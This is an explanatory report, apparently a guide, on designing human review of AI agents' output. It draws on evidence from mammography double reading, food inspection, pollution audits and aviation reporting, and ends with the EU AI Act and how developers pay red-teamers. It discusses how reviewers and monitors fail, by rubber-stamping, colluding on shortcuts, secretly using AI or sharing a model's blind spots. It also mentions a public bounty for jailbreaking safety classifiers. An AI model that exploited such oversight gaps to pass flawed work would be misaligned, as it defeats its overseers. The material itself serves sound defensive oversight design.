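Requiring both reviewers to flag an item lets more errors through than having one reviewer. A third reviewer would spend 15 hours a month on about 222 disputed items and would remove nearly all the false alarms. But the third reviewer would also overrule 13 correct flags, so for dangerous actions the employer should give the third reviewer more time or accept a flag from either of the first two.

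In breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for tests. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, settling disagreements this way reduces recalls with little loss of detected cancers.

### How much a second reader adds

The table is optimistic because it treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent. Two Dutch studies show how much less a second reader can add in practice. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist detected 63.9% of cancers on average, and two radiologists who discussed their disagreements detected 68.6%. If their misses had been independent and no discussion had discarded a correct flag, the pair would have detected 87%. Some cancers are probably so hard to see that almost every reader misses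 them.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of women recalled from 30 to 36. About one in five of the first reader's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, but only about one in eight of the extra recalls did. The extra recalls may be worthwhile in cancer screening, but an employer whose senior staff spend an hour investigating each flag should work out how much staff time it would take to find each additional error.

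The choice of second reader matters too. In the first Dutch study, two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies and found that the two readings differed in 0.4% to 22% of cases. Second readings by a subspecialist generally changed many reports. Not every change is a correction, but both findings about specialists favour sending a risky database change to a database engineer rather than to whoever is free.

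### Whether to show the second reviewer the first answer

People are more likely to agree with a colleague's decision if they can see it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare screening centres in England that hid the first reader's decision from the second with centres that did not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible.

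Agreement of this kind is a problem because a case on which both readers agree may never reach the third reader. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women than centres that showed it (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions, and hiding a decision from the second reader can't have affected the first.

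When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader was about as likely to call the woman back whether or not the first reader's decision was visible, so seeing a colleague's approval did not noticeably increase misses in this programme. But Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a programme without a third reader, in which pairs detected 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

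Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second takes almost no effort in software, so an employer should usually do it. The review tool can show the first reviewer's decision and notes after the second reviewer submits a judgement. It should also prevent the second reviewer from looking earlier. British screening software, for example, lets second readers reveal the first opinion themselves.

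### When a second reviewer makes people less careful

Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, can cancel the benefit of a second review. If two reviewers each relax and catch 55% of errors instead of 80%, together they catch about 80%, the same as one careful reviewer, at twice the cost in wages.

If pay depends on what the pair lets through, the first reviewer has less incentive to check carefully. When a careful colleague will catch 80% of what the first reviewer misses, the first reviewer's effort changes the outcome only a fifth as often, so the accuracy bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $375 to $1,875 per correct item. Scoring each reviewer on their own answer avoids this problem.

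In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested for loafing in a task that imitated mammogram reading. In each of two experiments, people searched images for rare targets. About 20 worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, people in pairs searched longer, found more targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone.

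When second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspector did. Second inspectors found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still outperformed people working alone. The groups were so small that the experiments could have missed modest differences in detection.

The evidence that a second check makes the first reviewer careless is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Cymek's first inspectors did not slacken, and neither did inspectors in an earlier experiment who searched images of a copper component for cracks, knowing that somebody would check after them. In interview studies, however, staff say they feel less responsible when a colleague will double-check a medicine dose. Loafing is clearer when two people monitor the same system at the same time. In one simulated chemical plant,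 pairs together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person did alone.

The first checker's reputation also affects how carefully the second one checks. In a study of document checking that Cymek describes, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. An employer who always has a junior colleague review the most respected engineer's approvals may therefore gain very little from the second review. Hiding the first checker's name and varying who goes first should help.

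In theory, people who can see one another's effort may try harder. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, model a line of workers who each see whether the previous person made an effort. The employer sets pay so that anyone who sees a colleague shirk will shirk too. One person's shirking would then ruin the whole project, so nobody shirks. An AI in the line always does its part, so shirking can't spread past it, which can make it more expensive to motivate the remaining people. Reviewers usually see only a colleague's approval, not the effort behind it, so they would need notes on what the colleague tested for any such effect to occur.

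### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two independent reviews also provide an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 15 errors in a batch, another finds 16, and 12 are the same. Between them they have found 19.

The first reviewer found 12 of the second reviewer's 16 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. If 15 errors are 75% of the total, the total is 20, so the two probably missed one. In general,

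estimated total = (errors found by first × errors found by second) ÷ errors found by both

Small numbers make the estimate unstable. If the two reviewers had shared 10 errors instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 24, with three missed by both. Somebody also has to confirm that the flags are real errors, because false alarms raised by only one reviewer will inflate the estimate.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes each reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. Reviewers with the same training often find the same errors hard to catch. The next table shows what happens with 40 errors when each reviewer catches 60% overall. In the second row, both catch 90% of the same half and 30% of the other half. In the third, they have opposite strengths, as a security specialist and a statistician might.

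| | Each finds | Both find | Found by at least one | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error equally hard | 24 | 14 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| Same weak spot | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Opposite weak spots | 24 | 11 | 37 | 53 | 40 |

When two reviewers share a weak spot, the estimate of how many errors they missed can be too low, for example two when they have missed ten. Another 20 errors of a kind that neither could recognise would not change the estimate. It is therefore safest to treat it as a minimum when reviewers have similar backgrounds. Planting errors can help, because the employer can then see whether both reviewers miss the same ones.

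The pair with opposite weak spots gives too high an estimate but finds seven more errors than the pair with the same weak spot. An AI second reviewer built on the model that did the work may likewise add less than its detection rate suggests, because it may share that model's weak spots.

The method takes more time when errors are rare. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, the example team needs second reviews of 2,000 items to get a batch with 20 errors, which takes 133 hours. If the AI is wrong on 1 in 1,000, the team needs second reviews of all 20,000 items, which takes 1,333 hours.

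### Food inspectors who worked in pairs

Second review can also improve the work people do alone afterwards. The best evidence comes from restaurant inspection, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial with the health department of Seattle and King County that randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to peer review.

For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then discussed the differences. Managers used the disagreements to decide what to cover in weekly training sessions and written guidance.

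The inspectors disagreed in about 60% of the joint inspections, although they were looking at the same kitchen. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) explains that they often agreed about the risk to food but cited different parts of the health code. The federal model code is nearly 800 pages long, so inspectors could easily cite different provisions for the same risk.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent. Because these were solo inspections, a colleague's presence can't explain the result.

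The trial had no known right answers, so it can't show how many of the additional violations were correctly identified. It also combined joint visits, discussion and targeted training, and any of these could have produced most of the effect. The department kept the programme, with one joint session every month or two, but Ho and Elias say substantial differences between inspectors remained.

Inspectors reported picking up useful habits from the visits, such as one veteran's practice of asking delis to take their meat slicers apart. Staff had feared that the visits would cause resentment, but one inspector wrote, "I do not feel so alone, which is nice," according to Ho.

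The example team could try a version that takes less time. Each week, the two people in each of five pairs would separately review the same 20 items, then spend an hour discussing their differences. The duplicate reviews would take about seven hours of staff time and the discussions ten, which together is about 4% of the team's working time. The items should include difficult ones, because two people who both approve 20 routine changes will have nothing to discuss.

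### Paying reviewers for agreeing

Peer prediction pays reviewers according to how their reports relate to other reviewers' reports, so it doesn't require a known right answer. The simplest version pays two reviewers when their answers match, which an employer might do if careful reviewers usually agree.

Reviewers can match perfectly without reading anything, as long as they all approve everything. To prevent this, more sophisticated schemes subtract the agreement that would be expected by chance:

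score = 1 if the two answers match, otherwise 0, minus the chance that their answers on unrelated items would match

Two reviewers who approve everything then score zero, because they also match on unrelated items. The next table gives each reviewer's average gain per item under both schemes, after subtracting the $3 cost of any careful check. The AI is wrong on 1 item in 100. The last row assumes that 5% of code changes are conspicuously long and that length is unrelated to errors.

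| What both reviewers do | How often they match | $10 for each match | $400 × chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 98.9% | $6.89 | $2 |
| Approve everything unread | 100% | $10 | $0 |
| Flag every long change unread | 100% | $10 | $38 |

With simple matching, a reviewer does better by clicking through, which earns $9.88, even when their colleague reads carefully. The corrected scheme fixes this, but it pays 19 times as much for flagging long changes as for careful reading, because reviewers who do so flag the same unusual items, which looks like informative agreement.

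Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. A scheme that relies only on the reviewers' reports, without advance knowledge of how their observations are distributed, can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something easier to observe. For any such scheme, there are situations in which reviewers would all be better off using the easier signal. If a shortcut is obvious enough, such as rejecting essays with many spelling mistakes, reviewers don't need to conspire to use it.

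Gao and colleagues compared these schemes with a simpler one. A trusted expert checks a random share of the items, the employer pays reviewers for agreeing with the expert on those, and all other items earn flat pay. The smallest share that makes careful work worthwhile is

share of items checked = cost of effort ÷ extra pay a careful reviewer expects on a checked item

If a careful reviewer on the example team expects $30 more per checked item than one who doesn't read, the expert has to check 10% of items ($3 ÷ $30). Each reviewer then benefits from being careful, whatever the others do.

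Gao and colleagues proved that using peer prediction to set pay for the items an expert doesn't check never reduces the number of expert checks needed and can increase it. Their proof assumes conditions met by every scheme of this type they knew of. The number can rise because the expert checks have to outweigh the money reviewers can make by coordinating on a shortcut. With the corrected scheme in the table, the expert would have to check 57% of items before reviewers earned more by all reading carefully than by flagging long changes.

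The proof counts expert checks and assumes rewards are free, which suits a university course that rewards students with marks. An employer has to pay reviewers money, which becomes expensive when errors are rare. To create a $30 difference when the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, the employer has to pay $3,750 for each error a reviewer catches among the checked items, or $37,500 when the AI is wrong on 1 in 1,000. Planting errors among the checked items avoids this expense, so it is the better method wherever someone can write convincing errors.

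Experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also cite their own earlier work, in which expert spot checks worked well over three years in a large class whose students graded one another. Problems arise when pay depends on agreement, but an employer can still use disagreement between reviewers to find confusing instructions or items that need a third opinion.

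### Telling reviewers how they compare

Peer comparison means telling reviewers how their results compare with their colleagues', usually without any financial reward or penalty. Most of the evidence concerns doctors. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested whether it reduced antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

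For 18 months, clinicians in the peer-comparison group received a monthly email with their rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. Those in the best tenth learned that they were "top performers". The others learned that they were not, and saw the top performers' rate. Some practices, including some in the peer-comparison group, had software that suggested other treatments or asked clinicians to justify each antibiotic in writing.

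Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the controls, but fell significantly further with peer comparison and with written justifications. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the year after the researchers ended these interventions.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the trial ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.2% | 11.8% |
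| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the controls, and the gap had shrunk from 9.4 percentage points to 5.5. The researchers suggest that clinicians had made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image, or that they noticed the end of a monthly email less than the loss of an on-screen prompt.

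*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits when clinicians received an education session and peer feedback. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate rose to 28.9%, reversing about half of the improvement. The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of either change the feedback caused. An employer who finds that comparing reviewers with their peers works should plan to continue it.

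It doesn't always work. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven randomised studies and found a benefit in four. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a pilot of the same three measures that Meeker's team tested. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, but the researchers could not attribute the fall to any of the measures.

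### When comparison does harm

Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, studied 199 primary care doctors for five months. Every doctor saw the rate at which their own patients had completed recommended preventive care, such as screening tests. Some also saw a list of the 25 doctors with the highest rates and their own position relative to them.

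Comparing doctors with their peers did not significantly improve their performance. UCLA Anderson Review's *Doctors, Subjected to Peer Comparison, Felt Increased Burnout* reports that average job satisfaction was 5.0 out of 7 with the comparison and 5.5 without it. Burnout was 2.5 out of 5 with the comparison and 1.9 without it. Satisfaction was still lower four months after the comparisons ended.

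Doctors who received the comparison also felt less supported by their leaders. In a third group, training leaders to explain the measure and support their staff prevented the harm, and satisfaction and burnout were about the same as in the group without comparisons. But doctors had also complained about being reduced to a single number and set against colleagues they normally worked with.

Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, re-examined Meeker's trial and found no such harm. Satisfaction was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale among clinicians who had received the emails, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They point to three differences in design. Clinicians control whether they prescribe an antibiotic, but not whether patients act on a reminder to have a screening test. Meeker's emails were also private,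 and any number of people could be top performers because ties counted.

Nobody has tested these features separately, so it isn't clear which of them protected the clinicians. All three are cheap to copy.

### What to compare among reviewers of AI work

Peer comparisons should use a measure that reviewers control. The number of errors that surface after approval depends heavily on how many the AI made, so it resembles the screening measure that annoyed the doctors. The share of planted errors a reviewer catches, shown with their false-alarm rate, is a much better measure than that number or a count of flags. For work without known answers, an employer could compare habits, such as how often reviewers run the code before approving a high-stakes change. The antibiotic trials may be a better guide to changing visible habits than to improving detection, because doctors can decide to prescribe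 less, while reviewers may need more skill to detect more errors.

Comparisons also need to allow for difficulty. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of easy planted errors and 50% of hard ones. If one gets 10 easy errors and 30 hard ones, and the other gets 30 easy and 10 hard, the first catches 24 of 40 (60%) and the second catches 32 (80%), though they are equally good. Assigning items at random prevents this. If specialists need different items, the employer can calculate how many errors an average colleague would have caught in the same mix, and report the difference between that number and the specialist's own count.

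King County faced the same problem when it began to display restaurant ratings, since a strict inspector could make a clean restaurant look bad. It rated each restaurant against others in the same ZIP code. Because inspectors mostly worked by ZIP code, this also cancelled much of the difference in strictness between them. Ho and Elias acknowledge that elected officials disputed the adjustment and that it was hard to explain to the public. Comparing reviewers only within groups also hides real differences between the groups, so an employer should occasionally check whether a whole group is too lenient.

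There is little reason to publish names. Meeker's emails were private, although Debra Goff, a pharmacist quoted by CIDRAP, credited their lasting effect partly to public shaming. The trial that circulated a list of top doctors produced no improvement and lowered satisfaction. On a team of ten, a list would also be unfair because a month's ranking on planted errors mostly reflects luck.

A private message every three months would suit the team better. It could show the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates, the range that luck alone would explain, and a fixed standard that everyone can meet. A reviewer who falls well below the standard could spend a day working beside a colleague who does well on the same kind of item, as the food inspectors did.

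## Keeping reviewers honest when others want an approval

A reviewer can see an error and approve the item anyway because the release is due on Friday, a client is paying for a clean report, or a manager has asked twice why the review is taking so long. Most of the reviewers described so far miss errors because they don't look or can't recognise them.

A bonus may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a contractor on the example team finds a serious fault and thinks blocking the release carries a 5% chance of losing a $30,000 contract. The expected loss is $1,500, eight times the $187.50 bonus for catching a planted error. An employer who raised the bonus to compete would be paying to offset pressure from its own managers.

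To tell misreporting from inattention, an employer can have the review tool store each reviewer's first judgement before anyone else comments on the item, then compare it with the final decision. Suppose 100 errors are later found. If reviewers had first marked 80 of them as faults but only 50 of those items were rejected, reviewers missed 20 errors, and another 30 were approved after a reviewer had marked them.

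Without such a record, the employer can compare how often reviewers flag planted errors in urgent and ordinary items. If 100 of the team's 400 monthly planted errors are in urgent items, and reviewers flag 60% of those but 80% of the rest, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shorter reading times on urgent items suggest that reviewers are rushing, while normal reading times with fewer flags suggest that they are seeing faults and letting them go.

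### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on misreporting comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have needed an audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator.

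Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Auditors can't have been taking all the measurements at that price, because doing the work properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees.

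*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform, which the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half the factories kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit.

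In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported particle levels in chimney gases between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of these factories, but the repeat readings found levels in that range at only 19%. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, when 59% actually were.

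Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the reformed factories than at the others. The false reports therefore didn't come only from a few bad firms or from people who couldn't use the equipment.

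About six months after the last audits, the reformed factories were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for small violations, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, an employer can expect honest reviews to change little if nobody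 has to fix the faults they report.

### Which parts of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. They can't say how much of the 80% fall came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay.

Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed factories from the first season, a year before accuracy pay began, so the other three parts of the reform together had some effect. When accuracy pay started, reported pollution at those factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy pay helped, but they did not randomise when it started, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

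The higher fee probably had little effect on its own. It was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but doing the work honestly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements. Without repeat visits, an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. Repeat visits would also have been less effective if factories had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have brought in business.

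The safest course for a review team is to copy the whole package. The repeat measurements need the most adaptation, because violations were common in Gujarat and AI errors may not be. Rechecking 20% of one reviewer's items covers 400 items a month. Those would include about four errors if the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, but usually none if it is wrong on 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, the team would have to rely mainly on planted errors to check the reviewer's accuracy.

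The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. An employer should therefore vary who rechecks whose work, and occasionally test the recheckers too.

### Who appoints, pays and overrules the reviewer

A team that wants its work released shouldn't choose the reviewer, pay for the review from its own budget or decide whether to renew the reviewer's contract. A central office can do all three and assign items at random to qualified reviewers. The fee has to be the same for an approval and a rejection, and high enough to cover a careful check.

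Random assignment has a drawback when reviewers need time to learn a complicated system. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors to a company for more than a year. An employer could similarly assign a reviewer to one codebase for a fixed term that the team can't shorten. Reviewers inside a company are never fully independent, because the central office and the product team answer to the same chief executive. Outside evaluators who rely on AI companies for money or access have a similar problem.

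Someone still has to be able to overrule reviewers, since some of their flags are wrong. In a month when the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, ten careful reviewers raise about 160 correct flags and 79 false alarms, so a manager who judged every flag correctly would overrule a third of them. When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the reviewers raise about 16 correct flags and 80 false alarms, and the same manager would overrule 83%. Managers who are right to overrule most flags may easily start overruling correct ones too.

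The person who overrules a flag should therefore not be the one waiting for the release, and should have to sign the decision and give a reason, so that overruling takes at least as much effort as flagging. An independent colleague can then recheck a sample of the overruled flags. At the lower error rate, one person could recheck all of them in about five hours a month, at four minutes each.

If a reviewer can quietly withdraw a flag after a conversation with a manager, the item will appear in the log as an ordinary approval. It is better for the software to save the flag at the first click, hold the item until somebody decides, and keep the original flag beside the final decision. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using AI agents guarantee access to incident records, independent review and a clear procedure for reporting failures. Gaube and colleagues suggest adding layers of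 oversight above the front-line reviewer, including a compliance officer who monitors what passes between reviewers and developers. That officer would be well placed to receive the list of overruled flags.

### What a false alarm costs the person who raises it

A reviewer is rarely certain that an item is wrong. If a correct flag earns B and a false alarm costs the reviewer F, flagging is worthwhile only when

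chance that the item is wrong > F ÷ (B + F)

The employer should use the same formula with different numbers. Suppose a missed error does $20,000 of damage and an unnecessary stop wastes $500. Stopping is worthwhile for the employer if the item has more than a 2.4% chance of being wrong. A contractor who gets $187.50 for a correct flag, and who expects to lose $1,500 by delaying a release unnecessarily, will flag only items with more than an 89% chance of being wrong. The contractor will therefore approve items between those two thresholds, even though the employer would be better off stopping them.

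The two thresholds would match only if a false alarm cost the reviewer less than $5. Official penalties for false alarms can be that small. Unofficial ones, such as a manager's irritation or a reputation for being difficult, are harder to limit. An employer can start by barring product teams from giving feedback on individual reviewers, and by judging false alarms only as a rate over several months.

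Planted errors also give reviewers some protection from pressure to approve. If the employer plants errors in 2% of items and the AI is wrong on only 1 in 1,000, about 95% of the errors reviewers find will be planted, and flagging a planted error delays nobody. A reviewer who can't tell which kind they have found has much less to fear from flagging it. This works only if reviewers flag the error before discussing the item with the team, because a manager who pleads for a release reveals that the item is real.

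### Reporting without punishment in aviation

Airlines have long experience of getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

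The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. Its staff remove identifying details, then circulate warnings about hazards.

The regulator also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the regulator normally won't fine or suspend the pilot, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

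An employer could make the same offer to reviewers who realise they have approved something dangerous, or who approved it under pressure. The reports should go to somebody outside the release team. But aviation's protection only limits what the regulator can do, and a pilot's employer may still react badly. Removing names also works much better among hundreds of thousands of aviation workers than on a team of ten, where everyone can guess who reviewed the database change.

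Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. A rise from five reports a month to ten might mean that pressure has doubled or that reviewers have started to trust the reporting system. Reports also usually arrive after the event, so reviewers still need the power to stop an item immediately.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who are held responsible for an AI agent's work but have no means to stop it. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

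Suppose eight members of the example team check carefully and two approve everything without reading it. When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the careful reviewers together miss an average of 3.2 errors a month and the other two together miss an average of 4. If the employer punished whoever approved each missed error, 44% of the punishments would fall on the careful reviewers.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how far the person overseeing it followed the instructions. If a company tells reviewers to examine every item thoroughly but gives them 15 seconds for each, those instructions can later be used to blame them.

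Others reply that people who can't be blamed for anything have little reason to check. The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe gives some support to both sides. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But punishing only the operator would have left Uber's weak supervision in place.

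The experiments on accountability suggest that personal responsibility can help, though less reliably among professionals than among students. Employers can hold reviewers responsible for what they control, such as opening the files, running the required tests and reporting what they find, rather than for every error they miss. Faking a check or hiding a known fault should have consequences even if no harm follows.

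After a missed error, the employer can test whether a careful person would have caught it. Four colleagues could each receive the item among their ordinary work, without knowing its history, since the error will look obvious to anyone who knows the outcome. If careful reviewers catch such an error 80% of the time, all four would miss it less than 0.2% of the time, but if they catch it only 30% of the time, all four would miss it 24% of the time. When all four miss it, the employer should look at the display, the time allowed or the choice of reviewer before blaming the person who approved it.

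### Reviewers who secretly use another AI

A reviewer paid to read an agent's code can also paste it into a chatbot and submit the answer as their own. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of a few dozen online workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. In late 2025 Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 21% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

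Neither figure is a good estimate for professional reviewers of AI work today. Summaries are unusually easy to hand over to a model, detection software makes mistakes, and AI tools have improved greatly since 2023. Handing work to a model is also harder to detect in most review work, because a click on "approve" contains no text to analyse.

A reviewer who uses AI may well catch more errors than one who doesn't. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked far more of them than the human testers did. The harm comes mainly from reviewers hiding their AI use. Confidential code may be going to an unknown service, and the employer may think it has independent opinions when it doesn't. If two reviewers both rely on the same model, the employer pays for a second review that adds almost nothing.

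Bonuses for planted errors don't prevent this, since a reviewer can use a cheap AI tool to find the errors and keep the bonus. If a model can find most of the planted errors, the employer should run that model itself and pay people to look for what it misses. The planted errors then need to include some that current models miss, such as the deleted information that no AI system detected in Litvak's test.

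Simple restrictions help somewhat. In a follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues, about 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. A determined reviewer can still photograph the screen. Most teams will probably do better to provide an approved AI tool, record when reviewers use it, and require them to judge each item before using it. A total ban makes sense mainly where the employer needs a purely human judgement, such as a preference rating for training a model.

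### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these arrangements for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, covered by Annex I. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it writes code.

The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Adding a reviewer therefore wouldn't let a company avoid the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

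Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

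For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. Employers must tell workers before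 using a high-risk system in the workplace.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new starting dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. It moved machinery to a group of products to which neither article directly applies.

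Neither article sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum workload or a rule about who pays the reviewer. The requirement for "authority" comes closest to protecting a reviewer who refuses to approve something, but Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. A company could give a trained reviewer a working stop button and still let the release manager decide whether to renew that reviewer's contract.

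## How AI companies and outside evaluators organise and pay for testing

AI developers rely on four main groups to test their models: salaried staff, contractors paid by the hour, members of the public competing for bounties, and outside evaluators. These groups differ in who pays them, how they earn the money and who learns what they found. The developer makes the final decision on releasing a model, so testers can delay a release only by persuading the developer.

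| Group | Who pays | What earns the money | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The developer | A salary, whatever the tests find | The developer, which decides what to publish |
| Contract testers and raters | The developer, often through a staffing firm | Hours worked | The developer |
| Bounty hunters | The developer | A fault of a specified kind | The developer, often under a confidentiality agreement |
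| METR | Mostly donors | A salary | The developer, then the public, sometimes with redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | A salary | The government and the developer, and the public when the institute publishes |

### What bounties and hourly pay reward

A bounty pays only for finding a fault, so thorough work that finds none earns nothing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with one general method, known as a universal jailbreak. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* page, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000. The prizes averaged about $15 per hour of effort, but the other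 335 people earned nothing.

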